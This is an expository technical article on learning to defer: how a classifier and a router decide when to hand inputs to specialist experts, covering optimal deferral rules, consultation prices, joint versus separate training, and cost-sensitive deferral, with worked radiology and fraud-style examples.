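# Learning to defer when experts are reliable only on some classes, and when errors have different costs

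## Deferring to experts who are good at only some classes

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that studies systems that can hand a decision to someone else. A classifier, meaning a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, normally answers every time, even when it has little basis for its answer. In a learning-to-defer system, either the classifier answers or the system passes the input to an expert, whose answer becomes the system's answer. An expert here is any person or fixed model that can take over. Experts can be wrong, and training takes their errors into account.

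Deferral is hardest when several experts are each accurate on some classes and poor on others. For example, a radiologist who mostly reads lung scans may be nearly faultless on pneumonia but mediocre on broken ribs. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) give radiologists of different specialties as a typical case in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*.

### The set-up and the system loss

Let the input be x, say a chest X-ray, and its true class be y, one of K possibilities. With K = 3, the classes might be "clear", "pneumonia" and "fracture". The classifier h gives the answer h(x). There are J experts, and expert j gives the answer m_j. The router r, which many papers call a "rejector", maps x to a number from 0 to J. If the number is 0, the classifier answers; otherwise, the expert with that number does. The notation follows *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick,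 2022), which points out that routing with several experts involves deciding both when to defer and to whom.

The system takes its final answer from one source instead of combining answers by vote. Verma and colleagues think this makes sense when each expert charges separately, as consultants do, but less sense when messaging five people costs no more than messaging one. To train the system, developers need a sample of inputs with their true classes and, in the standard version, every expert's answer to each input.

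The class posterior η_y(x) is the probability that the true class is y, given the input x. The expert utility α_j(x) is the probability that expert j is right on this input. An expert may have information that is not in x, such as what the patient said on arrival, so α_j(x) can exceed the accuracy of even the best possible classifier.

The simplest way to score the system is zero-one cost, under which every wrong answer costs 1 and every right answer costs 0. The system loss is then

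L(h, r) = E[ 1{r(x) = 0} · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + Σ_j 1{r(x) = j} · 1{m_j ≠ y} ]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, E is the average over inputs, and the sum runs over the J experts. For any one input the router picks a single source, so all terms but one vanish, and the term that remains records whether that source was wrong.

Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 X-rays through such a system. The classifier keeps 600 and gets 30 wrong, expert 1 receives 250 and gets 20 wrong, and expert 2 receives 150 and gets 10 wrong. The system makes 60 errors in total, so its loss is 0.06 and its accuracy is 94%. Its coverage, the share of inputs the classifier answers itself, is 60%. The loss doesn't depend on how the classifier would have done on the other 400 X-rays, so the classifier can be bad at fractures without raising the loss, as long as the router sends them to an expert who can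 read them.

### From abstaining to deferring

Classifiers that decline to answer are much older than learning to defer. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described the best rule for rejecting an input and the resulting tradeoff between errors and rejections. In the usual modern form, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs a fixed amount c. If the most probable class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the classifier should answer when p is greater than 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example c = 0.2, where the classifier answers when p is greater than 0.8 and so makes the same decision whether the true p is 0.88 or 0.96.

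The later cost-based model in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) relaxed part of this by allowing any schedule of costs for wrong answers, but it kept a single cost for rejecting. The reasons for rejecting also still concerned the classifier and not the person who receives the rejected case. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) sorts these reasons into ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and class, and novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the training data.

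In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) defined learning to defer by replacing the fixed charge for rejecting an input with the loss that the outside decision-maker incurs on that input, plus an optional penalty for deferring. They proved that learning with a fixed charge is the special case in which the decision-maker's loss is the same on every input. For instance, a rejection charge of 0.20 is equivalent to an expert who is wrong 12% of the time on every kind of input, with a penalty of 0.08 for deferring. Using a fixed charge therefore amounts to assuming that the decision-maker is equally reliable on every input.

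Their illustration already involves reliability that varies by class. A model for detecting melanoma is poor at the non-pigmented type, so a reject option would pass those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at that type, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. For illnesses the doctor knows well, the model should pass cases on more often than its own uncertainty would suggest.

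Madras and colleagues worked with two classes and one decision-maker. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, extended the framework to any number of classes and gave the first Bayes-consistent surrogate loss for it. This is a smooth training loss that, if minimised with unlimited data and models, would yield the optimal deferral rule. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, trained a classifier together with a router over several experts. Verma and colleagues then extended the consistent single-expert losses to J experts, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits them as the first to do so.

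### Specialists and the confusion matrix

An expert's confusion matrix lists, for each true class, the probability of each answer the expert might give. A specialist is an expert who is usually right on some classes and much less often on others. The table shows percentages for two invented specialists reading chest X-rays, with A strong on lungs and B strong on bones. Each expert's percentages add up to 100 along a row.

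| True class | A answers clear | A answers pneumonia | A answers fracture | B answers clear | B answers pneumonia | B answers fracture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90 | 5 | 5 | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Pneumonia | 5 | 95 | 0 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Fracture | 50 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 95 |

If the three classes are equally common, A and B are each right 75% of the time, so overall accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other. Sending each film to whichever of them reads its class better would raise accuracy to 93%.

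An expert's overall accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If 80% of films are clear, 15% show pneumonia and 5% show a fracture, A's accuracy rises to 88%, although A reads no film any better than before. Among 1,000 such films, 50 show a fracture, and A misses 30 of them, calling 25 of those 30 "clear".

Overall accuracy can make a useful expert look useless. Mozannar and Sontag ran tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten equally common classes, with a simulated expert who is perfect on the first k classes and guesses uniformly on the rest. With k = 5, the expert is right on 55% of all images, while their classifier, trained alone, scored 90.47%. Someone comparing only these two figures would never consult the expert, even though the expert is always right on the first five classes, which make up half of the images.

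Real people's accuracy may vary less between classes. In the same paper, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an average human annotator from crowdworkers' labels of CIFAR-10 images. This annotator was right 95.22% of the time overall, 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses. That gap of about seven points is worth using, but it is much smaller than the gap between perfection and guessing. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes an experiment that added noise to the same kind of human labels to produce three experts, each knowledgeable on a different set of four classes. The sets overlap in three places, and no expert is knowledgeable on dogs.

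Each row of a confusion matrix averages over all the inputs of a class. A radiologist who spots every displaced fracture and misses every hairline one can have the same row as a radiologist who misses fractures at random. When difficulty varies that much within a class, the matrix is only a rough guide to α_j(x).

### Choosing before the class is known

The table lists each expert's reliability by true class, but the router has to choose before the true class is known. Experts are consulted precisely because the class is unknown. The router can only use the input and what it reveals about the class.

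On films whose class posterior is 10% clear, 45% pneumonia and 45% fracture, the classifier can be right at most 45% of the time. If each expert's answers depend on the film only through its class, A's chance of being right is the average of A's three accuracies weighted by these probabilities, or 0.10 × 90% + 0.45 × 95% + 0.45 × 40%, which is about 70%. B's chance is the same. Deferring is clearly worthwhile, but A and B are equally good choices, and neither choice achieves the 95% accuracy that the right specialist would have on either disease.

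If the posterior shifts to 10% clear, 60% pneumonia and 30% fracture, A's chance of being correct becomes 78% and B's 61.5%, which favours deferring to A. Specialists are therefore most useful when the input already partly distinguishes the classes on which they differ, and the optimal rule compares these probabilities for each input. Training a classifier together with deferral can reduce the classifier's accuracy, a problem called classifier underfitting. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) find in *When More Experts Hurt* that this problem is inherent with several experts because the system must determine which one to trust, whereas with one expert it arises only under specific conditions.

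### What "cost" refers to

Papers on deferral use the word "cost" for different quantities, sometimes within one sentence. Mao's doctoral thesis (2025), *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, includes both computing resources and quality of performance in its summary of an expert's cost. DeSalvo and colleagues also include latency.

The simplest meaning is the expert's error, 1{m_j ≠ y}, which the system loss above counts. It treats a missed pneumonia and a false alarm as equally bad.

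A class-dependent cost drops that assumption. The hospital might assign a cost of 10 to calling a pneumonia film "clear" and 1 to calling a clear film "pneumonia". Mozannar and Sontag allow this by letting the expert's cost depend on the input, the true class and the answer given. It then matters which wrong answer an expert tends to give. For example, when A misses a fracture, A usually answers "clear", so the patient goes home.

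A consultation price is a charge for asking an expert, such as a doctor's fee or the computing bill of a large model, and it is paid whether or not the answer is right. Unlike the cost of an error, it can be known before the expert answers. DeSalvo and colleagues combine a price with an error term in the formula w_j · 1{m_j ≠ y} + β_j, where β_j is the price and w_j is the weight on expert j's errors (they use a different letter for this weight). The weight depends on the expert, not on the class, so doubling it doubles the penalty for all of expert j's mistakes, including the harmless ones. A method that uses this formula can therefore be described as cost-sensitive and still penalize a missed pneumonia and a false alarm equally when the same expert makes both errors.

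Suppose a film shows pneumonia, the router sends it to B at a price of 0.5, and B answers "clear". The zero-one cost is 1. The class-dependent cost is 10, and adding the price brings the hospital's total cost to 10.5. If B had answered "pneumonia", the hospital would still have paid the 0.5.

### Human review and model routing

The problem arises, for example, in human review of automated decisions. Mozannar and Sontag cite content moderation on online platforms, where an algorithm removes the easily detected material and a team of moderators screens the rest. More recently, *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a large language model that answers questions and can refer them to a limited pool of experts. The paper assigns separate costs to a wrong answer, to sending a question to the pool, and to each round that a question waits in the queue. The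 best policy accepts the model's answer when its probability of being right is at least 1 − M/c_e, where c_e is the cost of a wrong answer and M is the full cost of one more referral, including the delay it causes to others.

This is Chow's threshold again, with a rejection penalty that changes with the queue. The two rules are similar because Saketos and colleagues assume experts who are always right. Such experts have a constant loss of zero, so deferring to them reduces to rejecting. With specialists in the pool, the threshold would also have to depend on which experts were free and what the question seemed to be about.

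The other setting is routing among models, where the experts are programs of different sizes and prices. Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, routed multiple-choice questions in mathematics and history among three Qwen 2.5 language models with 7, 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters. When only errors counted, the largest model was the best choice for 82.2% of the questions. When consultation prices of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 were added, with the models' answers unchanged, the smallest became the best choice for 56.8%.

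These models differ in strength, but none specializes in particular classes. The "class" of a multiple-choice question is the letter of the correct option, and no model is better at questions whose answer is C. Cortes and colleagues make the same point and attribute the differences in competence to the complexity of the language in the questions. For experts with separate specialties, they used image datasets and created artificial experts, each perfect on its own part of the data. The largest part covered 70% of the data in one version and 40% in another.

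## The best deferral rule when all errors cost the same

Under zero-one cost, the best possible rule, called the Bayes-optimal rule, takes each answer from the source most likely to be right on that input. Applying it exactly requires knowing the class posterior η_y(x) and every expert utility α_j(x), probabilities that real systems can only estimate. Even so, the exact rule determines when a specialist is worth consulting and how much the consultation can improve accuracy.

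### Choosing for one input at a time

The system loss is an average over inputs, and the loss on each X-ray depends only on the decision for that X-ray. If the designer can use any classifier and any router, making the best choice for each x separately minimises the average.

For a given x the system has K + J options: it can answer with any of the K classes or defer to any of the J experts. Answering "class k" is wrong with probability 1 − η_k(x), so the best of these answers is the likeliest class. Deferring to expert j is wrong with probability 1 − α_j(x), whatever the classifier would have answered, so the best expert is the one with the highest utility. It remains to compare the likeliest class with the best expert:

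h*(x) = the class y with the largest η_y(x)

r*(x) = the expert j with the largest α_j(x), if max_j α_j(x) > max_y η_y(x); otherwise 0

The system is then wrong at x with probability 1 − max{max_y η_y(x), max_j α_j(x)}, and no other system can do better at x. If the two maxima are equal, predicting and deferring are both optimal. Mozannar and Sontag proved the rule for one expert, and Verma and colleagues extended it to J experts. This section follows the direct argument in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* by Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026).

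The optimal classifier h* is the same as it would be without any experts. Adding an expert cannot raise the lowest achievable error, as Liu and colleagues point out, because the maximum is then taken over a longer list. Both facts depend on being able to choose separately at every x, which real models cannot do.

When a router departs from the rule, its probability of being right falls by the difference between the classifier's and the expert's. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) derives this for a cascade, in which one model either answers or passes the input to a second model. If the classifier is right with probability 0.80 and the expert with probability 0.81, choosing the classifier causes one extra error per hundred such inputs. If every estimated probability is within 0.03 of the true value, choosing the source with the highest estimate lowers the probability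 of being right by at most 0.06 compared with choosing the best source.

### The utility of a specialist

Let a_j(y) be the probability that expert j is right when the true class is y. If this accuracy depends on nothing but the class, the expert's utility is the weighted average that gave radiologist A a 78% chance on films that were probably pneumonia:

α_j(x) = Σ_y η_y(x) · a_j(y)

The formula uses only the diagonal of the confusion matrix. When all errors cost the same, it doesn't matter which wrong answer an expert tends to give.

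Liu and colleagues simulated dog specialists for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each specialist is right 85% of the time on its own five breeds and 75% of the time on other breeds, and guesses on all other classes. Suppose a photograph certainly shows a dog, expert 1's five breeds have a total probability of 0.6, expert 2's have 0.2, and the likeliest single breed has 0.4. The utilities are 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.81 for expert 1 and 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.77 for expert 2. Deferring to expert 2 instead of expert 1 therefore lowers expected accuracy by four points, while not deferring at all lowers it by 41 points, because the likeliest breed is correct with a probability of only 0.4.

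Mozannar and Sontag's simulated expert is a more extreme specialist. Its accuracy is 1 on a set S of classes and 1/K on the others, where it guesses among all K, so the formula becomes

α(x) = P(S|x) + (1 − P(S|x))/K

where P(S|x) is the probability that the true class lies in S.

Suppose there are three classes with probabilities η = (0.45, 0.35, 0.20). Expert 1 is perfect on class 1, expert 2 is perfect on classes 2 and 3, and each guesses uniformly among the three classes on all other inputs. Expert 1's utility is 0.45 + 0.55/3, or about 0.63, and expert 2's is 0.55 + 0.45/3 = 0.70. The classifier does best by predicting class 1, which is right with probability 0.45. The system should therefore defer to expert 2, even though class 1 is the most likely class and expert 1 never misses it, because classes 2 and 3 are together more likely than class 1.

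The expert's guesses can determine whether the system should defer. Suppose there are ten classes, P(S|x) = 0.40, and the most likely class is outside S and has probability 0.45. Guessing raises the expert's utility from 0.40 to 0.40 + 0.60/10 = 0.46, which is above 0.45, so the system should defer even though the true class is probably outside the expert's specialty.

A router that deferred based only on whether the input belonged to the expert's specialty would leave this case to the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag trained such a router as a baseline, to recognise images from the expert's classes, and described it as a learned version of the optimal router. That description is accurate when the image makes its class clear. On ambiguous images the two rules can differ, because the optimal one also depends on how likely the classifier's best answer is to be correct.

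The one-point margin depends on how accurate the expert is outside S. In some simulations, Verma and colleagues used experts who are always wrong outside their specialty, which makes α(x) equal to P(S|x). With such an expert, the utility falls to 0.40 and the classifier should answer. Real specialists seldom fit either this pattern or uniform guessing exactly. A lung radiologist reading a bone film may do much better than chance, or may call most fractures "clear" and do worse. When the decision is close, the expert's accuracy on the weak classes therefore needs to be measured. It doesn't need to be measured to rule out an expert who does no better than uniform guessing on those classes if, with ten classes, one class outside S has a probability above about 0.53. At most 0.47 is then left for S, so the classifier is more likely to be right.

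### One specialist for every class

It might seem ideal to have a full set of specialists, with expert j perfect on class j and guessing uniformly on the rest. Setting S = {j} in the formula gives

α_j(x) = η_j(x) + (1 − η_j(x))/K = 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · η_j(x)

The right-hand side is a constant plus a positive multiple of η_j(x), so the experts rank by utility in the same order as their classes rank by probability. The best expert for x is therefore the specialist on the most likely class. To find that expert, the router has to find the most likely class, which the classifier already does.

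The gain over the classifier follows by subtraction:

max_j α_j(x) − max_y η_y(x) = (1 − max_y η_y(x))/K

If there are ten classes and the most likely one has probability 0.60, deferring raises the chance of a right answer from 0.60 to 0.64. The gain is largest, at 0.09, when all ten classes are equally likely.

These four points come entirely from the specialists' lucky guesses. When the true class is the most likely one, the specialist and the classifier are both right. Otherwise, the classifier is wrong and the specialist guesses correctly one time in K. If the specialists were always wrong outside their own class, the gain would be zero. Perfect knowledge of a single class adds nothing here because the router must guess that class before it can use the knowledge.

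Experts with broader specialties avoid the problem. Suppose an expert is perfect on the first five of ten classes and otherwise guesses at random among all ten. For some input, each of the first five classes has probability 0.19 and each of the others has probability 0.01. The classifier can be right at most 19% of the time, but the expert is right 95.5% of the time (0.95 + 0.05/10). Even if every class had its own single-class specialist, the best of them would be right only about 27% of the time (0.19 + 0.81/10). A specialist is useful when the input makes it likely that the true class is within the specialty but leaves unclear which class it is.

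### Why correlations between experts drop out

The best rule does not depend on whether the experts make the same mistakes or different ones. Each term of the system loss contains only one expert's answer, so its average at x depends only on how often that expert is right at x.

Whether experts make the same mistakes doesn't affect the best deferral rule, because the router must choose an expert before it sees any answers. Suppose two radiologists are each right on 70% of films with a given appearance. Deferring to either gives 70% accuracy, whether they fail on the same films or never fail together. Verma and colleagues assume in their consistency proof that experts are independent, but the sum they evaluate handles one expert at a time, so it doesn't require this assumption. Montreuil and colleagues don't assume independence.

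Correlations between experts' errors matter when a system combines their answers. On a yes-or-no question, a majority vote of three experts who are each right 70% of the time is right 78.4% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70% if they always agree. Voting can also fail when few of the experts are reliable on the class in question. Verma and colleagues tested votes among ten simulated experts on CIFAR-10. When only one or two of the ten were perfect on the image's class, a vote among the five highest-ranked was right less than 80% of the time, because the perfect experts could not form a majority. A router that sends the image to a single expert needs only one perfect expert, if it can identify that expert.

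Differences between experts across inputs still affect the rule through α_j(x), as they did for radiologists A and B, but adding an exact copy of an expert gives no benefit.

### Adding a consultation price

Suppose asking expert j costs β_j, in units where one error costs 1. Deferring to that expert then costs 1 − α_j(x) + β_j on average. The system should pick the expert with the largest α_j(x) − β_j and defer only if this difference exceeds max_y η_y(x), so the expert must be more accurate than the classifier by more than β_j. Mozannar and Sontag note that the same argument holds if the cost of asking varies with the input. With a perfect expert, the condition reduces to Chow's rule.

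In the three-class example, prices of 0.10 for expert 2 and 0.02 for expert 1 reduce their net figures to 0.60 and about 0.61, so expert 1 becomes the better choice. In the ten-class example, any price above 0.01 keeps the input with the classifier. Prices reduce the benefit of deferring most when each class has its own single-class specialist. With ten classes and a price of 0.05 per specialist, deferring is worthwhile only when the top class has a probability below 0.50, and at a price of 0.09 or more it is never worthwhile.

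Penalizing the use of experts also changes how inputs are divided between them and the classifier. When Montreuil and colleagues set a penalty of β/j for using expert j and raised β from 0 to 0.8, the share of inputs that their classifier answered itself rose from 77.4% to 93.6%.

### Comparing separately estimated confidences

An obvious way to apply this rule is to train two models. The first is a classifier trained on the true classes, and its top probability estimates max_y η_y(x). The second is trained to predict whether the expert answered each training input correctly, and its output estimates α(x). At test time, the system defers if the second model's probability is higher than the classifier's top probability. With J experts, a separate model predicts each expert's correctness, and the system chooses the expert or classifier with the highest probability.

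Mozannar and Sontag trace this method to *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019), which used it to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the back of the eye. Raghu and colleagues trained separate predictors of the algorithm's error and the doctors' error, ranked the photographs by the difference, and gave the algorithm those on which it had the greatest predicted advantage. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5% and the algorithm alone about 4%. Dividing the photographs between them lowered the rate to about 3.5%. Part of the improvement came from using the doctors' freed time to have several of them read each remaining photograph.

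The method is still a standard point of comparison. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) includes a version for experts that are models, which predicts the expert's top class probability and compares it with the classifier's. Using the top class probability in place of α(x), the probability that the expert is right, is risky with specialists because a model's confidence can be high on classes it has not learned.

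With unlimited data and unrestricted models, comparing confidences recovers the optimal rule, as Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge. The classifier can also learn from inputs that no expert has seen, which is useful because experts' answers are expensive. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) prove in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* that this can tighten the guarantee on the system's error when the best possible classifier is among those the training can produce.

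### How the method fails with a limited classifier

Mozannar and Sontag describe a two-class problem in which the inputs come from two groups. In the larger group, some inputs need a complicated curved boundary to separate the classes, and the rest cannot be separated using x at all. The expert has additional information and classifies this whole group perfectly. In the smaller group, a straight line separates the classes about as well as any classifier could. Another straight line separates the two groups. The classifier and the router can each use only one straight line.

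In the best system, the router's line sends the larger group to the expert, and the classifier's line separates the classes in the smaller group. But a classifier trained on its own is trained to minimize average error over all inputs. Most inputs belong to the larger group, whose classes no line can separate, so the resulting line probably won't separate the classes in the smaller group either. The router can still defer the larger group afterwards, but it can't correct the classifier's errors on the smaller one.

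To see the size of the effect, suppose 700 of 1,000 inputs belong to the larger group and 300 to the smaller. On the smaller group, the expert only guesses and is right half the time.

| Classifier | Right on the 700 | Right on the 300 | Accuracy alone | System accuracy with the expert taking the 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line fitted to all inputs | 490 | 180 | 67% | 88% |
| Line fitted to the smaller group | 350 | 285 | 63.5% | 98.5% |

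The classifier that is more accurate on its own performs worse when combined with the expert. Comparing confidences always starts from that classifier, the line fitted to all inputs, because the method's first step trains the classifier only to be accurate on its own.

The derivation of the optimal rule is correct, but it assumes that the designer can choose the best answer at every x independently. Under that assumption, the expert doesn't affect what the classifier should learn. A classifier restricted to a straight line violates the assumption, because moving the line to suit one input changes the answers on others. Improving accuracy on some inputs can then mean reducing it on others, so the classifier should prioritize the inputs that the system will keep rather than defer.

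Mozannar and Sontag checked this in 200 simulated problems with two groups, ten features and 1,000 training inputs each. Training the classifier and router together beat comparing confidences by 6.39 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 3.71 to 9.06. It also matched a system that was given the group of each training input. The advantage appeared only when the training loss put no weight on how well the classifier fit inputs that the expert already got right. With even half the usual weight, joint training did no better than comparing confidences.

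Finding the best pair of linear models is hard in general. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, built problems that some pair solves without error, and found that comparing confidences missed that pair, as did every other earlier method they tried, including Mozannar and Sontag's. They also proved that, even when a perfect pair exists, no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding one with an error rate even slightly below one half unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists believe is false. An ordinary linear classifier, by contrast, can be trained efficiently when a perfect one exists. Comparing confidences is appealing partly because it replaces a hard joint problem with separate, familiar ones.

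How much accuracy separate training loses depends on how flexible the classifier is. Charusaie and colleagues measure flexibility by the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. They show that in two-class problems, every family has some combination of data and expert for which separate training is less accurate than joint training by at least 1/(d + 1). For linear classifiers on ten features, d is 11, so the worst-case loss is at least 8 percentage points. They also show that, for well-chosen families, the loss is at most the router's VC dimension divided by the classifier's. This upper limit is uninformative when the two dimensions are equal, but falls to 1 percentage point when the classifier's is a hundred times the router's.

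Large neural networks are closer to the flexible end. Montreuil and colleagues trained separate networks to predict the classes and the experts' correctness. They trained the networks once together and once in two stages, and the mean accuracies differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. The problem can return even for a neural network when data is scarce. With 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and an expert perfect on five classes, Mozannar and Sontag's joint training reached 70.12% accuracy, while comparing confidences reached 62.33%. They attribute the gap to the fact that comparing confidences requires training two networks instead of one.

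## How class-dependent costs change the rule

When one kind of error does more harm than another, the most accurate expert may not be the best one to defer to. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, a study of fraud detection, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier work on deferral for neglecting such differences. This is true of most of the earlier experiments, but Mozannar and Sontag's general theory already allowed unequal costs for both the classifier and the expert.

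### The rule for a cost matrix

Let C(y, k) be the cost of answering k when the true class is y. For a classifier working alone, Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the rule: choose the answer with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the possible true classes. For an input x, the expected cost of answering "class k" is

R_k(x) = Σ_y η_y(x) · C(y, k)

The answer with the lowest expected cost is not always the most likely class. In Elkan's example, a bank can reasonably refuse a large credit card payment even if the payment is probably legitimate.

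The same matrix applies to an expert's answer, but the system doesn't know that answer in advance and has to average over it too. Deferring to expert j costs

Σ_y η_y(x) · Σ_m P(M_j = m | x, y) · C(y, m) + β_j

where P(M_j = m | x, y) is the probability that expert j answers m on input x when the true class is y, and β_j is the consultation price. The optimal system picks the cheapest of the K + J options for each input. If every error costs 1 and right answers are free, the two formulas reduce to 1 − η_k(x) and 1 − α_j(x) + β_j, which is the earlier rule.

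The inner sum is the expert's average cost on inputs of class y. It uses a whole row of the confusion matrix, whereas the zero-one rule uses only the diagonal entry. Suppose that calling a diseased film "clear" costs 10, calling a clear film diseased costs 1, and confusing pneumonia with a fracture costs 3. Suppose also that the posterior for some films is 10% clear, 45% pneumonia and 45% fracture. The lung specialist from the earlier table calls 50% of fractures "clear" and 10% "pneumonia". Radiologist D has the same accuracy as the specialist on each class, but calls 10% of fractures "clear" and 50% "pneumonia".

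| Option | Cost if clear | Cost if pneumonia | Cost if fracture | Expected cost | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "clear" | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9.00 | 10% |
| Answer "pneumonia" | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.45 | 45% |
| Answer "fracture" | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.45 | 45% |
| Lung specialist | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 2.62 | 70% |
| Radiologist D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.36 | 70% |

Deferring to the lung specialist gives the correct diagnosis far more often than answering "pneumonia", but its expected cost is almost twice as high, because half of the patients with fractures would go home untreated. D has the lowest expected cost, but only by 0.09, so the classifier would keep these films if the consultation price rose by more than that.

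In the table, each expert is like another answer the classifier could give. Elkan observes that a system never needs an answer if another answer costs no more, whatever the true class, and the same test works for experts. The lung specialist never costs less than D, so if D's fee is no higher, the router can ignore the lung specialist on every film. Comparing the two experts' accuracies, even class by class, would not reveal this.

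The rule also needs more information about the experts. With five experts and ten classes, the zero-one rule needs one accuracy for each expert and class, or 50 in total, while a rule with a general cost matrix can need nine probabilities for each expert and class, or 450 in total.

### When the ranking of experts reverses

With only two classes, each class has a single wrong answer, so it no longer matters which wrong answer an expert tends to give. Costs can still reverse the ranking of experts. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of having a disease and we can defer to one of two new experts, A and B. A detects 50% of ill patients (a sensitivity of 0.50) and correctly clears 98% of healthy ones (a specificity of 0.98). B has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.75. A miss costs 10 and a false alarm costs 1.

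| Option | Chance of being right | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to A | 0.884 | 1.016 |
| Answer "healthy" | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Defer to B | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Answer "ill" | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Under zero-one cost, A is the best option, and B is worse than answering "healthy" without deferring to an expert. With the unequal costs, B is the best option, and even answering "ill", which is wrong four times in five, is better than deferring to A.

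Among 1,000 such patients, 200 are ill. A misses 100 of them and raises 16 false alarms, while B misses 10 and raises 200 false alarms. A makes 116 errors with a total cost of 1,016, and B makes 210 errors with a total cost of 300.

Let a miss cost c and a false alarm cost 1. A's expected cost is then 0.10c + 0.016 and B's is 0.01c + 0.20. These are equal when c = 0.184/0.09, or about 2.04, so a hospital should prefer B for this patient if it considers a miss more than about 2.04 times as bad as a false alarm.

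The swap point depends on the patient. If p is the chance of disease, A and B cost the same when

c = (1 − p)/p × (0.98 − 0.75)/(0.95 − 0.50)

For a patient with a 2% chance of disease, this gives a ratio of about 25, so at a ratio of 10 that patient should go to A. Comparing all four options at every value of p gives these ranges:

| Best option | All errors cost 1 | A miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
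| Answer "healthy" | p below 3.8% | p below 0.4% |
| Defer to A | 3.8% to 34% | 0.4% to 4.9% |
| Defer to B | 34% to 94% | 4.9% to 60% |
| Answer "ill" | p above 94% | p above 60% |

Both experts remain useful at either cost ratio, but for different patients. The odds of disease at each boundary in the right-hand column are one tenth of the odds in the middle column. For the boundary between A and B, they fall from about 0.51 to 0.051. Making a miss ten times as costly therefore has the same effect on the decision as multiplying the odds of disease by ten.

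### Costs that depend only on the true class

This equivalence holds for any number of classes if the cost of an error depends only on the true class. Let w(y) be the cost of any wrong answer when the true class is y, and let right answers be free. The average weight at x is

E[w(Y)|x] = Σ_y w(y) · η_y(x)

Multiplying each class probability by its weight and dividing by this average gives a new set of probabilities that add up to 1:

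η̃_y(x) = w(y) · η_y(x) / E[w(Y)|x]

Let α̃_j(x) be expert j's chance of being right under the reweighted probabilities, with the expert's accuracy on each class unchanged. Then answering "class k" has expected cost E[w(Y)|x] · (1 − η̃_k(x)), and deferring to expert j has expected cost E[w(Y)|x] · (1 − α̃_j(x)) when consulting the expert is free. The first factor is the same for every option, so the zero-one rule applied to the reweighted probabilities is optimal.

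For the patient above, the average weight is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, and the reweighted chance of disease is 2/2.8, or 0.714. B's reweighted utility is 0.893 and A's is 0.637. From best to worst, the options are now B, "ill", A and "healthy", which matches their order by expected cost.

Developers can produce the same probabilities by changing the training data. Elkan proved that, for two classes, if the learning method ordinarily answers "ill" above a probability of 0.5 and the costs require a threshold of t, developers should multiply the number of healthy examples by t/(1 − t). With costs of 10 and 1, a classifier working alone should answer "ill" when the probability exceeds 1/11, so the multiplier is 0.1. A sample of 200 ill and 800 healthy patients becomes one of 200 ill and 80 healthy, in which 71.4% are ill.

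*Towards Cost-Sensitive Learning for Real-World Applications* (Liu and Zhou, 2012) treats moving the threshold, resampling the data and weighting the examples as forms of one method, called rescaling. Copying examples with high misclassification costs can cause overfitting, where a model learns accidental details of the copies. Costing avoids copies by drawing examples and keeping each with a probability proportional to its cost. The resulting samples are usually small, so costing combines classifiers trained on several of them. Lin (2014) cites Zadrozny and colleagues (2003) for this kind of reweighting and considers it well understood for two classes.

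In a deferral system, the weights must apply to the experts as well. If developers reweight the data for the classifier but estimate the experts' accuracy from the original data, the router would compare the classifier's 0.714 for "ill" with 0.884 for A and 0.79 for B for the same patient. It would choose A, at an expected cost of 1.016, instead of B, at 0.30. Resampling complete records, each with its input, true class and expert answers, applies the same weights to the classifier and the experts.

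### Which cost matrices reweighting can handle

Reweighting covers every two-class problem in which correct answers have zero cost, because each class has only one possible wrong answer, whose cost serves as the weight. It also works when correct answers have a cost, because subtracting C(y, y) from every entry for true class y lowers the expected cost of all options by the same amount and leaves the choice unchanged. The weights are then positive whenever a wrong answer costs more than a correct one.

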